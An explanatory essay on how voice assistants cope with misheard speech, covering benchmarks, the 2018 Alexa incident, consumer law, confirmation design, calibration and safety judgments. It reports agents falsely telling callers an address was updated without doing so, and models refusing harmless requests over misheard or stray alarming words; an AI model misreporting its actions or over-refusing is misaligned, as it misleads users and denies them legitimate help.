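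A text agent using GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks. The voice agents, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, completed 31% to 51% on clean audio and 26% to 38% on realistic audio. For the best voice agent, the drop from text to clean audio was much larger than the drop from clean to realistic audio.

Misheard words explain only part of the gap. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, completed 54% of the tasks in text, about the same as the best voice agent on clean audio. Much of the gap may therefore come from comparing a model that has time to reason with agents that have to reply quickly.

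Ray and colleagues also had two people identify the first serious error in each of 91 failed calls. The "clean" column covers tasks that text agents completed but most voice agents failed even on clean audio. The "realistic" column covers tasks that most voice agents completed on clean audio but failed on realistic audio.

| First serious error | Clean | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's reasoning | 13 | 16 |
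| Misheard words | 10 | 16 |
| Agent invented something | 6 | 6 |
| Agent missed speech or didn't respond | 1 | 4 |
| Agent ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated caller's mistake | 9 | 5 |

Misheard words were the first error in 23% of the failures under clean conditions and 33% of those under realistic ones. Mishearing often caused problems early in the call, when agents got names and email addresses wrong even though callers spelled them out, and then couldn't verify the caller's identity. Other failures had nothing to do with hearing, such as when one agent said it had updated a shipping address without using any tool to do so.

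In the shop calls, Ray and colleagues also added the difficulties one at a time. Accents lowered completion by an average of 10 percentage points, interruptions and other turn-taking problems by 7, and noise by 4. With accents, xAI's agent lost 18 points and Google's lost 1. The accents were synthetic, so real callers might get different results.

These scores are already out of date. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in its post *𝜏-voice* that an xAI agent released in April 2026 completed 67% of the tasks, which Sierra credits to reasoning. The same agent got 42% of its first attempts wrong in the single-value test. Better reasoning has evidently helped agents complete calls but has not made them reliable at taking down a name.

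### Failing the identity check

An agent that can't verify a caller usually can't do anything else for them. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 12 voice systems verified the caller in simulated calls to an airline, a healthcare HR department and an IT help desk. The rates ranged from 60% to 93%, with averages of 77% for cascades and 88% for speech-to-speech models.

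The cascades' speech recognisers may not be the only cause of that difference, because many of the failed calls ended when the agent went silent. Often the caller had just said something short, such as "Yes, that's correct", and the agent never replied. Among calls that reached a proper end, cascades averaged about 84% and speech-to-speech models about 89%, so the gap shrank from 11 points to about 4. The calls that finished may also have been easier, so this is only a rough measure of how much the silences mattered.

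Across seven systems, the cascades that transcribed names, dates and codes most accurately also tended to complete the most tasks (a correlation of 0.93). But two of those systems used the same recogniser and completed 61% and 47% of their tasks. The better one had a stronger language model, GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-5.4-mini, so task completion also depends on what the model does with the words it receives.

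Bogavelli and colleagues also found that agents can say exact values wrongly. An OpenAI speech-to-speech model read out only nine digits of a ten-digit number. Such errors make read-backs less reliable, because the caller may reject a number that the agent has recorded correctly.

### With the television on

Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, tested 14 voice agents on 100 simulated calls about energy bills. Each caller made between two and four requests, sometimes angrily. The best agent, Grok Voice, completed 44.7% of its calls. Background sound had a large effect on the average across all 14:

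| Background | Calls completed |
|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

Meyer and colleagues adjusted the background recordings to the same average level, so loudness can't easily explain why television was so much worse than traffic. The television recording was a news programme about technology. Some agents answered it as if the caller had spoken, and others cancelled their own replies when they heard it. An agent could transcribe the broadcast perfectly and still make this mistake if it didn't recognise that the speaker wasn't the caller.

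Meyer and colleagues don't report how many failures came from misheard words. Some failures may have come from settings, since three systems ran without noise reduction. Agents also failed more than 60% of the calls with no background sound. They sometimes dropped a request when the caller moved on to the next, or gave the wrong policy limit.

A company's records can make up for mishearing. In the test, the agent needed an account number, a name and one more detail to verify a caller, and the software accepted names that sounded like the one on the account. In 336 calls that the agents completed, about three in ten of the total, the caller passed the identity check only because the software accepted a similar name. The first letter still had to match, so the software rejected "Kamila" for "Camila". Accepting similar names would be risky if the name were the only check, as it was for Joan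 Hartley, but here the account number and the extra detail also had to match.

Of the 2,072 calls that the simulated callers considered successful, 54.2% had failed. Like Hartley, the callers heard the agent's assurance but couldn't see what it had done.

### Right result, wrong action

An agent can also reach the right result after doing something it shouldn't have. In *Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress*, Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a caller who wants a package sent to fifteen Oak Street. Because of noise, the agent hears "fifty" and places the order with that address. If the caller objects and the agent replaces the order with a correct one, the package still reaches the right house. A test that checks only the final result might count this as a success.

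Ivry and colleagues propose counting such a call as a failure. They would also fail an agent that never heard the number and guessed "fifteen" correctly. This makes sense as a test, though it seems harsh when the caller got what they wanted. The agent had no evidence for fifteen, and the same behaviour would usually send a package to the wrong address. If the caller's address were already on file, using it would not be a guess.

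Their review also describes the limits of existing benchmarks. *Pardon?* tests whether a model asks about missing information, but not whether it then uses the answer to complete a task. Tests of whether an agent chooses the right tool don't show that the tool works. *τ-Voice*, *EVA-Bench* and *τ-Elicitation* do follow a task to its end, but their results may not apply to other tasks, noises or callers.

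An agent's low score in noise also doesn't show that the noise caused its failures. To test this, Ivry and colleagues propose running the same agent on the same request twice, once with the original recording and once with the number replaced by silence, and comparing the results. They would measure wrong actions, completed tasks and extra work for the caller separately. They haven't yet tried this on real agents, and the figures in their worked example are hypothetical.

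### The Echo that sent a private conversation

In 2018 a woman in Portland, Oregon, got a call from one of her husband's employees in Seattle, who told her to unplug her Alexa devices. He had received recordings from inside the couple's house (Pullen, 2018, *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded*).

Amazon (2018) explained what had happened in a letter to two US senators. The couple's Echo, a speaker that runs Amazon's Alexa assistant, made four mistakes in a row:

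1. It took a word in the couple's conversation for "Alexa" and woke up.
2. It took what followed for a request to send a message, and asked aloud, "To whom?"
3. It took more of the conversation for the name of someone in their contacts, and asked whether that name was right.
4. It took something else they said for "right", and sent the recording.

Amazon's letter cites spoken confirmation as the protection against this kind of mistake, yet Alexa asked for confirmation and still sent the message. The couple evidently didn't notice the question, and Alexa took their conversation for an answer. The word it heard as confirmation, "right", is common in conversation. The confirmation also relied on the same microphone and speech recognition that had already failed three times, so it was not an independent check. Alexa asked only whether it had the right person, not whether anyone wanted to send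 a message. Requiring a tap on a phone screen would have made it much harder for background talk to confirm the message.

Amazon called such events "exceedingly rare" and knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mistaking a conversation for a request to send a message. But people can complain only if they find out, and this couple found out because the recipient phoned them. GigaLaw's *Senators Question Amazon About Echo-Recording Incident* reports that the senators were concerned that the device had "performed precisely how it was designed". Each step was a reasonable response to the words as the Echo interpreted them, so making each step work as intended would not have prevented the result.

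### Can a customer undo a mistaken order?

The Echo couple didn't buy anything, but a similar mistake could commit someone to a purchase. The main US rule for mistakes made when dealing with automated systems is in section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for states. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to the law firm Proskauer's article *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

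Under Arizona's *Effect of change or error*, a person who makes an error while dealing with a company's "electronic agent" (software that acts without a human reviewing each step) can avoid the effect of the error if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must promptly tell the company once they learn of the error, take reasonable steps to return anything they received, and not have benefited from what they received.

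Suppose someone wants one kettle and types "11". The customer can use this rule to cancel if the website takes the order at once, but not if it first displays "11 kettles" with the total price and a button to change the number. In that case, the general law on mistakes may still help. The rule gives companies a good reason to let customers review an order. Companies also can't remove the protection in their terms and conditions, since the District of Columbia's version, published by Justia, doesn't allow the parties to change it by agreement.

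The rule fits misheard speech less well, because it covers errors "made by the individual". A caller who says "fifteen" and gets fifty has made no error, unlike one who says "fifty" by mistake, and might do better to argue that they never agreed to buy fifty. The rule also covers only dealings with another person's electronic agent. If a customer's own assistant mishears them and sends the wrong order to a shop, the customer has made no error in dealing with the shop's software.

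It is also unclear what counts as a chance to correct an error in a spoken order. A company could argue that its agent asked "Fifty, right?" and heard a yes. The customer could reply that they never heard the question, or that they said "fifteen" again and the agent misheard that too. Arizona's text requires an opportunity to correct the error but doesn't specify how effective that opportunity must be. A company that sends the order to the customer's phone and waits for them to tap to confirm would have a stronger case, because the customer could see the number and the agent couldn't mishear the reply.

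## When is it better to act on a guess than to ask?

An assistant that isn't sure what it heard should ask when the answer is likely to prevent more harm than the question causes. Having a customer tap their phone to confirm makes sense for an order of fifty kettles, but it would be maddening for a song request. A short calculation shows when asking is better.

### The decision rule

The calculation uses four quantities:

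- $p$ is the probability that the assistant's best reading is right.
- $L$ is the loss from acting on a wrong reading.
- $c$ is the cost of asking, mostly in the user's time and patience.
- $r$ is the chance that the assistant will still be wrong after asking.

If the assistant acts on its best reading, the average loss is $(1-p)L$. If it asks, the user always pays $c$, and the remaining risk of a mistake adds $rL$. Acting is at least as good as asking when

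$$(1-p)L \le c + rL$$

Dividing by $L$ and rearranging gives the rule:

$$p \ge 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}$$

*CAPTURE* (2026), a study of assistants that remember users' preferences, also assumes that asking a question carries a fixed penalty and that the answer may be wrong.

Suppose, with invented figures, that hearing the wrong song costs the user 1 unit of annoyance and answering a question costs half a unit. These are the lowest values of $p$ at which the assistant should act:

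| Request | Loss if wrong | Asking always works ($r$ = 0) | Asking fails 3% of the time ($r$ = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a song | 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Set an oven timer | 10 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Send money | 100 | 0.995 | 0.965 |

In the last column, the threshold for sending money has fallen because asking has become less useful, even though a wrong payment is as bad as before. If the assistant is 97% sure of a payment, acting has an expected loss of 3 units. Asking has an expected loss of 3.5, since the 3% risk remains and the question adds 0.5.

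Even so, sending the money and asking are both poor options, and the assistant should look for a third. Displaying the name and amount on the user's phone might cause 1 unit of inconvenience and leave a 0.1% risk of error, for an average loss of 1.1 units. Telling the user to make the payment in the bank's app might cause 2 units of inconvenience, which is also better than guessing. The rule compares only two options, so a developer has to add any others. It also treats every loss as something to trade against a few seconds of annoyance, which stops making sense for severe harm.

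When the question is "Could you repeat that?", $r$ can be large. Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (1999), in *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction*, cite an earlier finding that the system misrecognised 16% of remarks after understanding the previous one and 44% after mishearing it. They suggest that people over-pronounce when they repeat themselves, which makes their speech harder to recognise. Modern recognisers do much better than those of the 1990s, but repetition may still work worst for the people who most often have to repeat themselves.

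In the kitchen timer case, "fifteen" had a 57% chance of being right. If the listener confuses the two numbers equally often in either direction, hearing the number again lowers the chance of error from 43% to 10%. Under the rule, asking is better when setting the wrong timer would be more than about three times as bad as asking the question.

It is sometimes safer to act on a less likely reading. Suppose a user asks for a cooking timer and the assistant can't tell whether they said "fifteen" or "fifty" minutes. If they wanted fifty and get fifteen, the timer rings early and they reset it. If they wanted fifteen and get fifty, dinner burns. Suppose the first mistake does 1 unit of harm and the second does 20. Even if the assistant is 87% sure that the user said "fifty", setting fifty minutes does 2.6 units of harm on average, while setting fifteen does 0.87. An assistant that can't ask should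 therefore set the shorter timer and tell the user what it did.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers worked out this kind of rule long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

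Horvitz first compares acting with doing nothing. If acting does $B$ units of good when the user wants it and $H$ units of harm when they don't, acting is better when $p$, the probability that the user wants it, is above $H/(H+B)$. If opening an unwanted calendar does three times as much harm as opening a wanted one does good, LookOut should open the calendar only when $p$ is above 75%. Allowing the system to ask creates two thresholds, one above which asking is better than doing nothing and a higher one above which acting is better than asking. Both can change with the situation. For example, someone absorbed in other work will mind an unwanted calendar more, which raises the threshold for acting.

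A user who makes a garbled request has asked for something, so doing nothing is right less often than it was for LookOut. The lower threshold still matters when the sound may have come from a television rather than the user.

Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, measured the losses from misunderstandings, which others had estimated by intuition. Sixteen people asked a spoken system for directions around a virtual city, and Skantze counted the extra syllables each misunderstanding added. This is a reasonable measure, since the total number of syllables in a conversation was the best predictor of how satisfied people were.

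The loss from mishearing a destination was about 262 syllables, because the user might walk to the wrong place. Checking with "An ATM?" took fewer than ten. On these figures, the system should accept "ATM" without checking only if it is more than about 96% sure. Between roughly 47% and 96% it should check, and below that it should have the user start again. When someone described their surroundings with "I can see a two storey building", the loss from a mistake about "two" was only about 11 syllables. The system should accept the word if it is at least 71% sure and otherwise ignore it, because asking would never be worthwhile.

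One conversation can therefore need several thresholds. In *A Principled Approach for Rejection Threshold Optimization in Spoken Dialog Systems*, Bohus and Rudnicky studied a system for booking conference rooms and used the measured harm from errors to set a separate threshold for rejecting speech at each stage of the conversation.

### Getting language models to weigh the cost

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes deciding whether to ask as a special case of the problem of how much to give up for information before making a decision, which statisticians and engineers studied in the 1950s and 1960s. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies that theory to language models. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and predicts the likely answers to a question. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden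 of asking. In the symbols above, this means asking when the value of a question, $(1-p-r)L - c$, is positive.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on a guessing game in which a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. For comparison, they had models ask questions until their confidence passed a fixed threshold. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best fixed threshold was 0.9 when each question deducted 0.01 points and 0.5 when each deducted 0.10. The decision rule predicts this, since a larger deduction for asking makes it better to guess sooner. A threshold tuned for patient users would therefore annoy hurried users with too many questions.

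The new method can ask too many questions when the penalty for asking is high. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 points, against 3.65 for the best alternative. But it did worse than the best alternative when the penalty was 0.10 or more. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while a model that never asked anything scored 0.

Another approach is to ask the question that would most reduce the model's uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how far the answer shifts the model's probabilities towards the user's true goal, and notes that models otherwise tend to ask generic, safe questions. This should produce better questions, but reducing uncertainty isn't always useful. For example, learning whether a caller said "a" or "the" may not change what the assistant does.

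Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared asking questions to reduce uncertainty with asking them to improve the result. On ambiguous questions, GPT-5.4-mini answered about equally well either way, but it asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions when it aimed to reduce uncertainty. In a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, their method satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

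Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested what happens when users can correct an answer afterwards. Their method then asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, because wrong answers were easier to fix. The other methods didn't adapt. Ordinary reasoning models asked less as they reasoned more, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to improve the answer rather than to decide whether to ask. Developers therefore can't assume that a model with more time to think will ask when it should.

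These users were simulations, and in the main tests they corrected every answer they recognised as wrong. Real people often let mistakes pass.

### Ways to check a guess

An explicit confirmation is a question the user has to answer, such as "Did you say fifteen minutes?" With an implicit confirmation, the assistant states its guess and carries on unless the user objects, as in "Timer set for fifteen minutes." Mycroft AI's *Confirmations*, a guide to designing voice assistants, uses a timer as its example of implicit confirmation. The assistant can also start with a step that is easy to undo, or give an answer that covers both readings of the request.

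| Response | If the guess is right | If the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | The user answers a needless question | The user can stop the action before it happens |
| Implicit confirmation | The user hears a few extra words | The user has to notice and object |
| Reversible first step | The user may have to wait or finish the task | The user can undo it, if they notice in time |
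| Answer covering both readings | The user gets some irrelevant information | The right answer is still there |

Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide from a speech technology company, recommends implicit confirmation when confidence is high and a mistake would do little harm. It recommends explicit confirmation when confidence is low, before a payment, and before anything the application can't undo. It warns that users may not notice an error in an implicit confirmation, or may be unsure how to correct it.

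In Skantze's study, users didn't correct 82% of the system's wrong implicit confirmations. That figure is probably too high for a modern assistant, because the system used fragments such as "a red building" with unnatural intonation, and people often didn't realise that it was checking. Users also failed to confirm about a third of the explicit questions in which the system's interpretation was correct.

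Krahmer and colleagues studied 120 calls to two Dutch train timetable systems. These systems could use implicit confirmations, such as "When do you want to travel to Swalmen?", which checks the station while asking for the time. When the system had a detail wrong, 92% of replies to such questions contained a correction. But there were only 29 of these cases, and Krahmer and colleagues had already excluded exchanges in which the caller accepted a wrong result, so the 92% doesn't measure how often people let a mistake go. Correcting a mistake did take effort, since replies to a wrong implicit confirmation averaged 7.1 words, compared with 3.4 after a wrong explicit one.

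They suggest using implicit confirmation while the conversation goes smoothly and switching to explicit confirmation when replies become long or contain corrections. They found that when users were explicitly asked to confirm something wrong, only 57% of their replies were a "no". An assistant should therefore wait for a clear yes before it acts, instead of going ahead because nobody objected.

Implicit confirmation and reversible steps both work by reducing the loss from a wrong guess, but only when the user notices it. If users catch and fix a mistake with probability $d$, and fixing it costs $k$, the average loss from a wrong guess becomes

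$$L' = (1-d)L + dk$$

Suppose a bank holds each payment for ten minutes and sends the customer a message with a cancel button. If nine in ten customers would catch a wrong payment, and cancelling it means a loss of 1 unit, the average loss from a wrong payment falls from 100 to 10.9. With $c$ at 0.5 and $r$ at 0, the assistant then needs to be 95.4% sure to act, instead of 99.5%. If customers catch only 18% of mistakes, like Skantze's users, the loss is still about 82 and the threshold falls only to 99.4%, so an undo button that most customers miss gives almost no protection.

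A reversible step can also be a less precise version of the task. When LookOut couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the right week and let the user choose the day. Horvitz calls this "doing less", and it gives the user something useful even when the system hasn't worked out what they meant.

Covering both readings, as in a reply about both kinds of mole, works best for written information. It works less well aloud, because the listener has to sit through the answer they didn't need, and it becomes impractical with five readings. It is unsuitable for most actions, since a user who meant to text Joe wouldn't want the assistant to text Joan too, but an assistant unsure whether the user said fifteen or fifty minutes could set both timers.

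### People who say yes to everything

Explicit confirmation protects the user only if they listen to the question. Suppose an assistant is right about 99% of payments and always asks first. The correct answer is yes 99 times out of 100, so the user will probably start saying yes without listening.

If they do this half the time, half of the wrong payments still go through. With the figures used earlier, those mistakes cost 0.5 units averaged over all payments, and asking costs another 0.5. The total is 1 unit, the same as making every payment without asking. The assistant would still appear careful, and the company would have a record of someone approving each wrong payment.

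OpenAI warns that trivial questions can get users into the habit of saying yes. The decision rule leaves out this effect because it treats each question separately. A developer could raise $c$ to allow for it, though the right amount would be hard to measure.

It helps to ask questions that a person can't answer with yes, such as "Is that one-five or five-zero?" or "Who should I send it to?" Nuance mentions forced choices, like the first example, as a form of explicit confirmation. These questions take slightly more effort to answer, so they are worth saving for actions that matter. They also protect against a recogniser that mistakes background conversation for agreement, as the Echo did.

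Repeated questions are also a problem when the answers don't help. Microsoft's design guide *Disambiguate before acting* warns against endless clarification loops and suggests suppressing a feature when confidence is extremely low. That makes sense for an unrequested suggestion, but someone who has asked for help needs another way to get it, such as typing, choosing from a list or speaking to a person.

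### Can a model tell how sure it is?

The rule works only if $p$ is calibrated, so that guesses given a 90% probability are right nine times in ten. Suppose a model gives its guess about an oven timer a 98% probability, but its guesses at that level are right only 82% of the time. The model will act because 98% is above the 95% threshold, and its average loss will be 1.8 units, compared with 0.5 for a reliable question.

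The two percentages come from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), which tested models on 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98, but only about 82% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 did better. When it had only the relevant documents, its answers rated 90 or more had an average confidence of 94.5, and 94.8% were right. Only 65% of its answers rated 80 to 89 were right, but there were just 20 of them. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong, so the models were probably less overconfident than these figures suggest.

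ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was newer than several models that beat it. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone, but models evidently differ enough that a developer has to test the one in use.

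Models can be much more overconfident about long or difficult tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time and achieved it 22% of the time. In an extreme case, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 suitable problems, it predicted a 62% success rate and solved 10%. Its ratings were still informative. When one solved problem was paired with one unsolved problem, it had rated the solved one higher about 71% of the time.

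If a model's confidence ranks its guesses well but is too high, a developer can partly fix the problem by checking past results and converting the numbers. For example, a stated 98% becomes 82%, and the decision rule works again with the corrected number.

However, the conversion has to suit the conditions. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) found that Whisper's confidence scores were reasonably reliable on clean and moderately noisy speech. In heavy noise, 11% of the word pieces it produced were wrong but had a score above 0.7. A second program that spotted suspicious pieces and lowered their scores cut this to 6.6%. A developer who checked Whisper's scores only in a quiet office would trust them too much on a busy street.

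Asking the model whether it heard properly may not help. *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (Javadi, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2-Audio on increasingly damaged recordings. The model usually predicted that it would transcribe them reliably, even when it then made many errors. A small program that read signals inside the model's sound-processing component was much better at sorting recordings by how well the model would transcribe them. Such a program could prompt the assistant to ask the user to repeat themselves before the model starts to answer.

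Extra reasoning can make a model's confidence less reliable. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they solved problems. On logic problems, the average gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence and its accuracy grew from 34 percentage points before solving to 47 after, although in other subjects confidence was often better calibrated after solving. A model that reasons at length about a garbled request might likewise become too confident in one interpretation.

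Training can make an agent's confidence more reliable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) used the outcomes of earlier attempts to train agents to predict whether their current attempt would succeed, and their confidence became a more reliable early signal. A company could try the same with garbled requests by recording which guesses users corrected. But this record would miss mistakes that callers can't see. Joan Hartley hung up satisfied after the agent had changed a stranger's address, and if the company counted her call as a success, it would train the agent to be more confident in such mistakes.

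Most of these tests concern answers to questions, not interpretations of garbled requests. They are good evidence that developers shouldn't take a model's stated confidence at face value, but they don't show how inaccurate that confidence would be when the model guesses a mumbled surname.

Very high confidence thresholds are also difficult to check. A model that is 99.5% reliable makes about one mistake in 200 payments, and one that is 98.5% reliable makes about three. A company with only a few hundred recorded payments couldn't reliably tell them apart. This is another reason to confirm every payment and keep confidence thresholds for actions where mistakes do less harm, since a threshold of 80% or 90% is easier to test.

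### Who gets the questions

If an assistant uses the same confidence threshold for everyone, most of its questions go to the people whose speech it most often gets wrong. Suppose it asks whenever its confidence is below 0.9, and two people, one of whom has slurred speech, each make 20 requests a day. Its confidence falls below 0.9 on ten requests from the person with slurred speech and one from the other, so the person with slurred speech gets ten of the day's eleven questions.

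That assumes the confidence scores reflect how hard the speech is to understand. In one set of slurred recordings that Hernandez and colleagues used, even the less certain half had an average score well above 0.9, so this assistant would seldom ask those speakers to clarify and would act on its wrong guesses instead.

Clarifying questions are a greater burden for someone with slurred speech, and they help less. Suppose a mistake in a text message causes 5 units of inconvenience. For someone who speaks clearly, answering a question might cause 0.5 units and leave a 2% chance of error, so the assistant should act without asking if it is at least 88% sure what the user meant. For someone with slurred speech, speaking again might cause 1.5 units and leave a 20% chance of error, which lowers the threshold to 50%.

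So under this rule, the assistant guesses more often for people who are hard to understand, and they get fewer questions but more wrong messages. If the assistant is 60% sure, acting causes this person 2 units of trouble on average, and a spoken question causes 2.5. Both are poor service, but if the assistant displays two likely readings and lets the person tap one, the question might cause 0.3 units of trouble and leave a 2% chance of error, for a total of 0.4. Changing the kind of question helps far more than changing the threshold. A recogniser adapted to the person's voice would also help, because the assistant would have less to ask about.

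### Speed and control of one's own words

People who can't rely on speech often use communication aids, such as tablets or eye-tracking screens that speak the words they select. Ordinary conversation runs at well over a hundred words a minute, but many users of these aids produce fewer than fifteen. At that speed, a five-word answer to a clarifying question takes more than twenty seconds, and by then the conversation may have moved on. Aids therefore predict words and sometimes whole sentences, and a good prediction can let the user reply in time to take part.

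The danger is that the prediction replaces what the person wanted to say. In the worst example, facilitated communication, a human helper supported a disabled person's hand or arm while they typed. Many families believed they were hearing a relative's thoughts for the first time. In controlled tests in the 1990s, researchers showed the helper and the disabled person different pictures, and the typed answers matched what the helper had seen. The helpers were generally sincere and didn't realise that the words were their own.

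A person using predictive software has much more control, because they can read a suggestion and reject it. But rejecting it takes effort. Suppose someone types "tired sis" and the aid offers "I'm tired, but it's always lovely to see my sister." They may have meant that their sister was tired or that she was tiring. If a correction takes half a minute, they may accept a sentence that is only roughly right or warmer than they feel, and the listener can't tell which words they chose. A tap on a suggestion is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, especially for the people who find typing hardest.

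An aid can reduce this risk by offering short completions before whole sentences and including alternatives that differ in meaning. Always keeping the typed words as an option also helps, because "tired sis" may be all the sister needs to hear.

People also differ in how much help they want, and the same person's preference may change with the situation. Someone buying coffee may be happy for the aid to speak the first plausible guess, but may want it to leave every word alone when they describe a symptom to a doctor or argue with a relative. Dong and colleagues say that users should be able to go ahead without answering a question. LookOut let users set its thresholds for asking and acting, and a communication aid could offer a separate setting for each kind of conversation.

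## How should safety judgments change when the words are uncertain?

Garbled words can make a harmless person look dangerous or hide that someone is in danger. Suppose a programmer asks a voice assistant, "How do I kill a child process?", a routine question about stopping a program that another program started. If the speech recogniser drops the last word, the assistant receives "How do I kill a child?" and will probably refuse. It might also lecture the programmer or flag the account for review.

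Suppose someone who has taken an overdose says, in a slurred voice, "I've had all my pills and I can't stay awake." The speech recogniser writes "bills" instead of "pills". An assistant that takes the transcript literally might offer tips on budgeting and sleep.

In both cases the assistant needs to work out what the person probably said, while allowing for the chance that its guess is wrong. Making it more cautious about alarming words wouldn't help either person. The programmer would be even more likely to get a refusal, and the message about bills contains no alarming words.

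### The words or the purpose?

As with the question about getting rid of a mole, an assistant may be unsure of the words or of the purpose. Suppose a transcript reads "How do I get rid of my aunt?" With invented figures, there is a 90% chance that the user said "ants". Of the people who really do ask about an aunt, perhaps one in a hundred has violence in mind, and the rest want a long visit to end. If nobody who asks about ants means harm, the probability of a violent purpose is:

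$$0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

An assistant that treats the transcript as certain would put the probability at one in a hundred, which is ten times too high.

The answer to "Do you mean insects or a relative?" shows which word the user meant. If the user meant a relative, the chance of a violent purpose rises to one in a hundred, and repeating the sentence more clearly won't change that. Adding "She's been here for three weeks" would lower it, though someone who meant harm could say the same thing.

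Even when experts can read every word of a message, they disagree about whether it suggests a crisis and what kind. In *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025), four experts sorted 206 messages by the kind of mental health crisis they suggested, if any. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. They rarely confused suicidal thoughts with anything else, so the danger is clear in some messages.

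OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to assume good intentions by default, which is a sensible starting point for the question about the aunt. But a user with good intentions may still be in danger. The person who took the pills means no harm to anyone else and still needs help urgently.

### Weighing every reading

An assistant can score a possible response by multiplying its value under each reading by the probability of that reading, then adding up the results:

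$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i P(r_i)\,V(a, r_i)$$

Here $a$ is a response, $r_i$ is one reading of the request, and $V$ is the good minus the harm that the response does if that reading is right. As with the cooking timer, the loss depends on which reading the assistant got wrong.

Suppose that each of the two garbled requests has a 2% chance of a grave meaning. All the figures in this table are invented:

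| Request received | Response | Value if harmless (98%) | Value if grave (2%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill a child?" in a chat about programming | Explain how to stop a child process | 10 | 0 | 9.8 |
| | Refuse | −5 | 0 | −4.9 |
| "I've had all my bills and I can't stay awake" | Offer budgeting tips | 5 | −1,000 | −15.1 |
| | Ask about pills and give emergency advice | −1 | 0 | −1.0 |

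The grave reading is equally likely in both cases, but it changes the best response only for the message about bills. The assistant can safely explain how to stop a computer program, because those instructions wouldn't help someone who wants to hurt a child. But if the other user has taken an overdose, budgeting tips could delay urgent help. On these figures, the tips would be the better response only if the chance of an overdose were below about 0.6%.

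A possible dangerous meaning can also be a reason to say less. If an answer does 10 units of good in 49 cases out of 50 but 1,000 units of harm in the other, it does 10.2 units of net harm per case on average. The assistant should then leave out whatever makes the answer dangerous.

A calculation like this can justify almost anything if someone makes the harm large enough. If an overdose counted as a million units of harm, a one in 100,000 chance of an overdose would be enough for the assistant to question everyone who mentions being tired. Developers can limit this by counting only the readings that the words or context support. "I can't stay awake" doesn't suggest an overdose by itself. But "I've had all my bills" is odd English, and "pills" sounds like "bills" and would explain the sleepiness.

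### Reconstruct first, then judge

An assistant should judge the safety of what the person probably said, not of the garbled words. In a conversation about programming, it can restore "process" and see that the request is harmless. If it considers that the message about bills may have meant "pills", it can recognize a reason to worry. Disguised wording can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so judging the restored meaning can make a model safer as well as more helpful.

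Some models react to an alarming word even when it plainly doesn't belong. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) studied this in eight fairly small open models. One test added a single unrelated word, such as a slur or a sexual term, to the end of each of 20 harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost always answered. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than when the added word was neutral. In nearly all of those refusals, the model treated the stray word as part of the request.

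In another test, Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-4B in a separate chat which word was in the request by accident. Even where the model could almost always identify the word, adding it raised refusals by 19 to 33 points. The requests were already harmful, so refusing them wasn't a mistake. But the result suggests that a stray word can affect a model's reply even when the model can identify it.

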